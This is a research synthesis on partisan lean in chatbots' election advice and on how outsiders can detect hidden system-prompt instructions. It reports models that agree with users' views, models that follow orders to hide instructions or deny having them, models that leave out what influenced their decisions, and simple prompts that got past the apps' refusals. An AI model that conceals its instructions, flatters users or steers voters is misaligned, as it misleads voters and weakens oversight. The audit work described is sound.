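On 21 October 2026, thirteen days before the US midterm elections, the research group Convovo, working with Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. Convovo used each company's API with the company's own web search switched on. It gave the models the name of each race but no candidates or parties. It asked for one name and told them not to hedge, evade or list both sides without deciding.

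Convovo asked the question three times per race, so each model gave 1,437 answers. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) calculated the totals from the published data.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

When the models named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4 per cent of the time and Grok chose the Republican 91.7 per cent. These percentages exclude refusals and answers naming other candidates, though some press reports gave them as shares of all answers or all races. Out of all 1,437 answers, GPT chose Democrats in 75 per cent and Grok chose Republicans in 66 per cent.

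The wording explains why the models named anyone so often, but not why they made opposite choices, because both got the same question about the same races. Convovo ran the test from New York, which may have affected the search results, but both models were tested from there.

According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), the two models agreed in fewer than 10 per cent of races. This adds little to the percentages above, because two models that chose parties at those rates regardless of the candidates would agree about 10 per cent of the time.

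The models also used different sources. Grok linked to a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers, to the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 per cent, and to X in 41 per cent. It also cited non-partisan reference sites such as Ballotpedia and VoteSmart. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) notes that GPT relied on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI, so commercial agreements may have influenced which pages it found.

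The difference began with what the models searched for. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT sometimes researched the Democrat but not the Republican opponent. Grok compared the two more often and was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a major controversy, so it did not choose by party alone.

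Models may answer very differently when given information about the voter. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested twelve models with descriptions of voters, such as one who was socially and economically conservative. Grok 4.1 Fast refused only 6.7 per cent of the time and split its choices almost evenly, at 45.0 and 48.3 per cent. It is an older model than Grok 4.7, so the difference in their results may be due to the model version as well as the wording of the question. But Convovo's question included no information about the voter's views, which left more room for the models' own leanings.

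### The same races without search

Convovo also ran the test with search switched off. In one version, it listed the candidates' names and parties and asked the model to pick one. Grok refused on all three tries in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. In a pilot test of 30 races without search, GPT chose the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once, and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat three times.

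GPT prefers Democrats even when it has no search results. This suggests the preference comes from its training, or possibly from text that OpenAI adds to API requests, as it appeared to do with GPT-5 in 2025. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice is largely fixed in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, whereas Grok's depends mainly on its search terms and sources.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Grok's refusals show that it usually won't name anyone without search, but not that the search results decide the party. Grok writes its own queries and chooses which pages to use. If its training or a hidden instruction led it to look up crime and consult a conservative voter guide, Convovo would have seen the same pattern. The full test also removed search and added the names and parties at the same time, as 林 points out. Seeing the party labels might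 have made Grok more cautious.

Convovo could test Parikh's explanation by giving each model the pages the other had retrieved. If Grok then recommended Democrats, its sources would be the main cause. If it still recommended Republicans, the cause would be its training or its prompt.

### Unexplained text in Grok's requests

Convovo wrote no system prompt for the test, but every Grok request contained about 1,240 input tokens (roughly 900 English words) that the researchers had not sent, according to 林's account of the study's limitations. The researchers could not see or remove this text.

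The extra tokens may be hidden instructions, as Begeek suggests, but they may also have more ordinary explanations. A model with search needs a description of its search tool and how to use it, which counts as input. xAI is also known to insert its own text ahead of some API requests. Comparing the token counts with search on and off would show how many of the extra tokens come from the search tool.

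A source-trust instruction among those tokens could explain some of the results. An instruction like xAI's July 2025 line on media viewpoints would matter mainly when search was on, and could make Grok rely less on newspapers and more on X and partisan guides. But nobody outside the company has shown that Grok 4.7 received such an instruction, and a preference learned in training could produce the same choice of sources.

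### The API and the consumer app

OpenAI told TechCrunch that tests through the API do not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. It also said that it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default in political conversations. Convovo's results support the first point, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the question used in the API tests. Since the wording was the same, the difference must come from something in the products, such as a system prompt, a filter or a different model version.

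Parikh said that simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced recommendations similar to those from the API. If so, the safeguards hide the models' preferences without changing them. The press accounts give no figures for these attempts. OpenAI's reply also does not address people who use its models through other companies' products. Someone who builds an election guide on GPT-6.1 Sol starts with the behaviour that Convovo measured and has to write instructions to change it.

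The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested the ChatGPT app itself. Between 31 October and 3 November, the researchers recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With the memory setting hidden, two AI models then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

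ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol had named one in 78 per cent of its answers to Convovo. The questions put to ChatGPT were different. A typical one asked whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most, and did not forbid hedging. The differences in wording and product probably both contributed to the gap.

Memory moved the answers towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, but some answers changed much more. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Memory did not substantially change which sources ChatGPT cited. Hagar's laboratory notes did change citations, but they explicitly included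 the user's party or favourite publisher, whereas real memories may contain only hints.

This audit identifies a cause more convincingly than most because the researchers changed only the memory setting and compared answers from the same account. They can therefore attribute the difference to memory, though they can't explain the slant that remains with memory off. The results are preliminary, and personalisation may have a larger effect than they suggest, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

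Other products may be less restrained. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

### Six systems and users with assigned politics

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested how answers depend on the user by randomly assigning political views to scripted users. In each of 7,500 conversations, the user revealed a view over seven messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The other subjects were Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. Some users asked the question without first revealing a view. Two AI models scored the answers from 0 to 10, and Timoneda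 counted an answer that took no position as a refusal.

On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7 per cent of the time. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, its answers averaged 8.40 for the most liberal users and 4.82 for the most conservative. Gemma 4 refused all 900 times. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of answers to strongly conservative users and 3 per cent of answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 refused 85 per cent of the time. When it did answer, it averaged 0.07 for strongly conservative users, which is close to their own views, and a moderate 4.05 for strongly liberal ones.

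Timoneda ran Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek locally, so no company could have added a hidden prompt to those conversations. Gemma's silence on abortion must therefore come mainly from its training. Timoneda reached GPT, Claude and Grok through the companies' APIs, so text added by the companies could have affected their answers. Search probably didn't affect them, because the conversations did not include a search step. The question's wording can't explain the differences between users, since they all asked it in the same words.

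Grok's answers on climate change show how hard it is to infer a hidden instruction from slanted answers. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its answers to strongly sceptical users averaged 6.78. Between 22 and 31 per cent of its answers to sceptics took their side outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Agreement with the user explains this better than a hidden instruction to doubt mainstream authority. Such an instruction could produce these answers, but it should also affect users who reveal nothing about themselves, and the first answers those users got averaged 9.64. Agreement with the user is not a complete explanation, because even users who strongly accepted the science got answers averaging only 8.35.

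Grok was also the only system that adjusted its answers on gun control to fit the views on abortion that the user had revealed earlier. Every system agreed with users about pizza, but Grok did so most strongly, which suggests that its tendency to agree with users extends beyond politics. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathized with it. Grok's average score was 10 out of 10, a year after its predecessor had praised Hitler on X.

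GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both judges and subjects of the study. The main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone. The scores correlated at 0.74 with those of a human coder, which is good but leaves room for error in individual answers.

### Facts and false claims about elections

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found that Grok did not simply pass on whatever partisan sources it retrieved when asked about election rules and rumours, although Convovo's results might suggest that it would. Working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, they collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026. For each of ten states, they asked 15 ordinary questions about voting and 5 that contained a false or misleading claim, in English and Spanish.

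The models rejected 91 per cent of the misleading claims in English and affirmed about 1 per cent. Grok 4.3 gave ambiguous answers at most 4 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for Gemini and 22 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark. It directed users to reliable sources in more than 90 per cent of its answers, and was the only model to refute a misleading claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

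None of the models tended to cite partisan sources, and none linked to X. Four months later, Grok 4.7 was linking to X in 41 per cent of its answers to Convovo. The two tests used different releases and reached search in different ways. De la Fuente and colleagues sent their questions through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, while Convovo used xAI's own search. The subject probably mattered too, since government sites have official answers to questions about ballot deadlines but not about whom to vote for.

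Grok did less well on ordinary voting questions, where 66 per cent of its English answers were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 scored 89 per cent and Gemini 84, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek and Muse Spark scored between 61 and 64. A political instruction isn't needed to explain Grok's score, since three other companies' models did slightly worse.

Some of the errors seem to come from the available sources. When asked whether Pennsylvania voters would be told about a mistake on a mail ballot, all six models said in at least one language that a wrong or missing date could by itself invalidate the ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Six separately written system prompts are unlikely to contain the same outdated rule. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30 to 83 per cent, so differences between the models must have mattered more there.

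Small changes in the question also affected the answers. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but if the number is missing, officials can check the voter's signature instead. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this alternative, but only 4 of 36 did when they asked broader questions about voting by mail. The researchers asked each question only once and did not use the consumer apps for five of the six models, so the differences between models are approximate.

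The web pages a search finds can also change without any change to the chatbot. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots say about the election. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude used established non-profit voter guides in the first round but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. The site becoming easier to find is at least as likely to have caused this shift as a new instruction to trust partisan sites, though someone who saw only Claude's answers might have suspected the instruction.

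The Post also asked six chatbots to write voter guides that October, and the guides contained serious errors. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites this test as evidence that chatbots sometimes invent races or misidentify candidates. Such errors could favor one party or be random, and the number of errors alone doesn't show which.

### Comparisons over time

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots around September 2025, asking every question three times, each in a new chat. It compared the results with a 2024 analysis by the researcher David Rozado that used the same wording, and such a comparison can show that a chatbot has changed. The tests mostly used the consumer products, so the results include the effect of whatever system prompts were live at the time.

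Most of the mainstream chatbots still leaned left. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements on economic and social issues, but it scored as an "establishment liberal" on a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. A single hidden instruction to be conservative would probably have affected both results, so the difference suggests that the change was limited to certain subjects or depended on the wording.

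Brookings says that fine-tuning most likely caused Grok's shift, and cites Musk's overnight fix to its answer about threats to Western civilisation. The speed of that fix doesn't favour fine-tuning over a new prompt, because changing a prompt is quicker than fine-tuning a model. In the New York Times replay test, changing the prompt was enough to change Grok's answers.

Brookings attributes the conservative scores of Gab's Arya to fine-tuning, but the beliefs listed in Arya's 2024 system prompt could have had the same effect. Arya's answers also varied between repetitions on 42.5 per cent of the questions.

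Truth Social's search tool cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet it scored left of centre on both quizzes. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, for example, it cited an article about the Chinese Communist Party. The model probably answered from its training and added citations that had little influence on the answer. This is a reason to doubt that Grok's sources alone determined its choices in Convovo's test, although a quiz about general values depends less on search than a question about particular candidates.

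Average scores can hide large changes in a model's positions. Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. With refusals counted as 5, the midpoint of the scale, the average went from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3, a slight move to the right. Grok 3 had agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users when it took a position and 1.9 for moderately conservative users. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives, but its averages for strongly liberal users fell to between 3.9 and 4.7.

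The change fits Musk's public statements about what Grok should be, but Timoneda points out that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training decisions. The cause could also be a change in the text that xAI adds to API requests. Researchers could have tested this by running both releases with the same added text, but they can no longer query Grok 3.

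## Detecting a hidden instruction from the answers

An audit can find a slant in a live chatbot's answers, but it rarely shows whether a line in the system prompt caused it. Convovo, for instance, could count the extra tokens in its Grok requests but could not read them. Outsiders can still try to infer the hidden instruction from the answers. Detecting that the prompt has changed is easiest, identifying which way the change pushes the answers is harder, and recovering the wording is hardest. A method that works for one of these tasks may not help with the others.

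### Noticing that something changed

The most relevant test is Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* for companies that suspect someone has copied their system prompt. Kröger and Barkett adapted it to look for ideological steering. It is a black-box test with five steps.

1. The tester chooses a few questions and asks each one several times, once before the suspected change and again afterwards.
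2. An embedding model converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
3. The tester averages the "before" vectors, averages the "after" vectors, and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.
4. For each question separately, the tester pools the answers, deals them at random into two new groups of the original size, and computes the similarity again. The tester repeats this shuffle many times.
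5. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one or lower. If it is below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real grouping should look like any shuffled one. Shuffling the labels within each question keeps the same mix of subjects in every group. Otherwise, one group might differ from the other just because it contained more answers about abortion.

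Suppose a tester asks one question twice before the change and twice after it, and the embedding has only two numbers. The answers before the change are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and those after it are (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9). The averages are (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), with a similarity of about 0.10. There are six ways to split the four answers into a "before" pair and an "after" pair. The real split and the same split with the labels swapped both give 0.10, while the other four give at least 0.98. The p-value is therefore 2/6, or 1/3, even though the answers changed sharply. This is the lowest p-value possible with two answers on each side, so a test this small cannot produce a significant result.

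Adding questions solves this problem because each one multiplies the number of possible splits. Five questions with two answers per side allow 6⁵, or 7,776, splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/7,776, or about 0.0003. A handful of questions can therefore be enough if the change affects most of the answers.

### Kröger and Barkett's experiments

Kröger and Barkett used five broad questions in each of three experiments. In the first, they took a neutral prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" and added a sentence that gave the model one of 20 outlooks on religion, from Catholic to atheist. In the second, the added text made the model quietly sympathetic to one of 20 conspiracy theories or political controversies, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. The questions covered subjects such as economic inequality and what schools should teach, and did not mention these theories.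 In the third, they rewrote parts of Grok 4's published prompt to reflect a conservative Christian worldview.

To measure false alarms, they also compared answers produced under identical prompts.

| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
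| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Rewritten Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These are strong results for detecting a change. There were five false alarms in 196 comparisons, fewer than the roughly ten expected at a threshold of 0.05.

It is less clear what the test detected. It found the hidden conspiracy theories at least as easily as the openly religious prompts, even though the questions were unrelated to the theories. One explanation is that the conspiracy prompts also changed the model's style, since several included instructions to use a subtle or delicate tone. In one example from Kröger and Barkett, the neutral answer on abortion lists areas of agreement and disagreement, while the steered answer begins with "I believe" and argues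 for protecting unborn children in ordinary paragraphs. An embedding could reflect the missing lists as well as the new opinion.

The Grok result covers only one rewritten prompt, so the 37 detections out of 37 appear to be repeated runs of the same comparison rather than 37 different changes. The absence of false alarms in 13 comparisons is also weak evidence, because a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce none about half the time.

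The rewrite also changed the prompt much more than any of xAI's published edits did. It added a guideline about "Judeo-Christian ethics" and slanted four others, one of which became an instruction to judge media viewpoints against "biblical values". The neutral baseline was xAI's own prompt, which already contained the line on biased media viewpoints and the permission to make "politically incorrect" claims. The experiment therefore did not test whether an outsider could have detected either line when xAI first added it. That would require running Grok with and without each line.

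### What an alarm leaves open

Prompt Detective can flag trivial changes to a system prompt. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors could produce a detectable shift, a limitation acknowledged by Kröger and Barkett. Their controls compared identical prompts, so they can't show how serious this problem is. A stricter control would add a harmless sentence of the same length as the biased one. If a line about subscription prices triggered detection as often as the biased line about newspapers, a positive result would be weak evidence of political bias.

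The test can also miss a change. It averages the vectors for all the questions before comparing them, so shifts in opposite directions on different questions could partly cancel out. Comparing each question separately would avoid this but would require more tests.

To detect a change, a tester needs answers from before it happened. Comparing answers over time won't reveal an instruction that has been in the prompt since the product's launch, because the earliest answers already reflect it. If the tester can run a published prompt on the same model without any added text, the resulting answers can sometimes serve as the baseline instead.

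A daily test with a threshold of 0.05 would raise about 18 false alarms a year on a system that never changed. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5 per cent, the tester could lower the threshold to 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. The toy design with five questions could not reach that threshold, because its smallest p-value is about 0.0003, but it could with three answers per side instead of two.

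Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists prompt edits, fine-tuning, different hardware and requests sent to the wrong server as possible causes. Such changes are common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 live API services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each service reported for the next token. These probabilities are more informative than the answer alone, but many services don't disclose them.

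Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in AI services, including one in Grok 4. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI did not reply. Their method costs about 14 cents a year per service and can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it can't tell whether a change came from a new prompt or new hardware. It would also miss an edit that affected only the Grok bot on X, where users noticed the incidents of May and July 2025.

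Collecting more answers would not necessarily reveal the cause, as Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Suppose a model would begin an answer with "Yes" 80 per cent of the time and "No" 20 per cent of the time. If the deployer adds software that halves the first probability and triples the second, users will see "Yes" 40 per cent of the time and "No" 60 per cent. A retrained model could produce the same split without the software. The proof covers any probabilities for words that the original model could already produce.

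Camargo extends the argument informally to hidden prompts and search. A real prompt can't produce every possible pattern of answers, so a tester may be able to rule out some causes. But this usually requires more than the answers alone, such as an experiment with search switched off or a reference copy of the model.

### Naming the direction

Someone has to examine the content of the answers to find out which way a change pushed them. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing the answers with political parties' positions, but warn that existing tests may be too expensive to run often and may miss changes in emphasis.

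Reading answers one at a time can miss such changes too. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that add caveats to one side's arguments or scrutinise that side's ideas more closely. Each caveat may be defensible, and the bias appears only across many answers. A tester can detect it by asking matched questions about left-wing and right-wing subjects and comparing how the model treats them. To detect a source-trust instruction, the matched questions could instead differ in their best source, with a newspaper report for one and an official document for the other.

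Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models tailor their answers to the person they assume is asking. If so, a political questionnaire can also mislead a tester about the hidden instruction. Suppose a deployer adds a line telling the model to be more agreeable. If the model assumes an academic is asking, its answers might move to the left, and the tester might report a political instruction that doesn't exist. Asking the same questions as several different kinds of user would help expose this error.

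Another approach is to list possible instructions and calculate which one best explains the answers. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, did this with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. The base model reads a short description of an assistant, then a question, and assigns a probability to the answer that the suspect system gave. For two descriptions, A and B, the score is

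score = log P(answer | A) − log P(answer | B)

A positive score favours A. One answer is usually weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of many. If each answer were 1.2 times as likely under A as under B, thirty independent answers would together favour A by a factor of about 240. In practice, the base model's scores made the evidence look stronger than it was.

In the main experiment, a small model received a hidden prompt about a secret desire to harm the user, with an instruction to be helpful and harmless for now. It then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed answers that revealed the secret. With 30 answers, the base model distinguished this system from one with no system prompt with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the probability that a random set of answers from the prompted system scores higher than a random set from the other,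 so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.48 when given both candidate prompts and asked which one had produced the answers, and the model that wrote the answers scored 0.36.

This is surprisingly good evidence that ordinary answers can carry traces of a hidden instruction that neither people nor chatbots notice. But the method works only if the right description is on the list. With six candidates, it chose correctly 50 per cent of the time from ten answers and 56 per cent from thirty, compared with 17 per cent by chance. A vague description, such as "The assistant has a hidden intention", mostly detected that the model had some system prompt. The experiments used only models with seven billion parameters, and the hidden prompts were far more dramatic than a line about media bias.

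An order to hide something can even make a model's answers seem to lean the opposite way. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word in the system prompts of seven models and told them not to hint at it. Each model wrote short stories, and a second copy of the model tried to pick which of two stories had been written with a given word in the prompt. No story contained the word, but the guesses were right up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For Grok 4 the figure was 64 per cent.

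When the researchers told the models to avoid every association with the secret word, the guesser's accuracy fell to 30 per cent for Grok and 9 per cent for GPT-5.4. The models wrote so far from the word that the guesser systematically chose the wrong story. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, told to hide the word "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a road. A tester who knew about the order to hide the word could reverse the guesses and be right most of the time, but one who didn't know would confidently give the wrong answer.

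It is uncertain how much of this applies to political answers. A word such as "violin" suggests scenes and objects that an instruction about newspapers does not. The traces also depended on the kind of writing. Holtzman and West found no traces in short jokes. In five-paragraph essays, which are closer to an answer about policy, only one of the five models they tested revealed its word at a rate clearly above chance.

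### Recovering the wording

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model to infer prompts from the answers to normal questions. The model's reconstructions were usually close to the original prompts in meaning, but matched them word for word much less often.

Different system prompts can produce nearly the same answers. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how a company could recognise a copy of its prompt from a suspect product's answers. Their test checks whether those answers are closer to the original product's answers than answers produced under an unrelated prompt are. When they completely reworded the copied prompt but kept its function, the test still detected it, with an AUC of at least 0.889 on all six tasks with Claude. This helps a company catch a copyist, but it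 also means that answers may not reveal whether xAI told Grok to presume bias in "subjective viewpoints" from the media or in everything the media reports, even though the second instruction would be much harder to defend.

Most of the prompts in these two studies define a whole job, such as analysing contracts or acting as a specialised chatbot, so they shape nearly every answer. A source-trust instruction may be one line among dozens and affect only questions that need a search, so the choice of questions matters. Chen and colleagues found that the prompt explained 24.4 per cent of the variation in their similarity measure on average. The figure was 43 per cent for maths problems, where prompts can change how a model sets out its reasoning, and under 2 per cent for general knowledge questions, many of which have one standard answer. A question with one standard answer, such as the capital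 of France, is unlikely to reveal an instruction about which newspapers to trust.

An outsider who already has a leaked or published prompt to test has an easier task, because they can in principle run it on a copy of the model and check whether the answers resemble those of the live product. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the average AUC was 0.876 when both sets of answers came from the same model and 0.725 when they came from different models. A tester without access to the deployed model would therefore often get an unclear result.

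A change in tone can also hide a match. In one short-answer task, adding a sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, close to chance. The same sentence had almost no effect on the general knowledge questions. A deployer who updated a chatbot's tone and source instructions together might unintentionally conceal the change to the source instructions.

### Asking the model

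Asking a chatbot for its instructions is a shortcut, but the answer isn't always reliable. The system prompt is in its input, and in February 2025 Grok accurately revealed the line about Musk and Trump. In May 2025, however, Grok's account of its instructions conflicted with its own replies. A chatbot with search may also just be repeating a prompt it found online.

A model can also follow an order not to mention an instruction. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, told GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, to respond to political statements as a Democrat, a Republican or a more radical version of either. The model mentioned the assigned identity in 18 to 89 per cent of the reasoning the researchers checked, depending on the identity. When they also told it never to mention the identity, the figure fell to zero, but the identity still affected its answers. The radical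 Republican role raised its rate of agreement with the statements by 32 percentage points without the secrecy order and by 39 with it.

Newer models may behave differently, but they can also leave out what influenced them without being told to hide it. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion as a factor in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where this changed the decision. Given two applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as too high in one and acceptable in the other. A chatbot that leaves out a newspaper because of its system prompt could similarly give a reasonable explanation unrelated to the prompt.

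Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds more often than the other models did. When evaluating university applications, it discussed race in 67.5 per cent of its initial responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues note that Grok sometimes mentioned such a factor only to call it irrelevant. They tested its responses about applicants, and it may not disclose its own instructions as readily.

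Training can make denials even less reliable. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a secret fact or instruction and to deny knowing it when asked. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Many readily confessed at first, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated investigator that could chat with each model and submit ten guesses then found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Adding the best tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. These behaviours came from training, so the figures do not show how often an investigator would find an instruction in a system prompt.

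A chatbot's denial is weak evidence that it has no hidden instruction, because a deployer can add a sentence telling it to deny having one. An admission is usually stronger evidence, particularly if the chatbot repeats the same specific wording in separate conversations with search switched off. But none of these studies measured how often a model reports a source-trust instruction it has, or invents one it doesn't. Researchers could measure both rates by including such an instruction in half of their test conversations and asking about it in all of them.

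For now, a model's account of its hidden instructions is most useful as a suggestion of what to test. If a chatbot recites an instruction about biased newspapers, and the same model is available without the product's prompt, a tester can collect that model's answers with and without the instruction and check which set is closer to the live product's answers.
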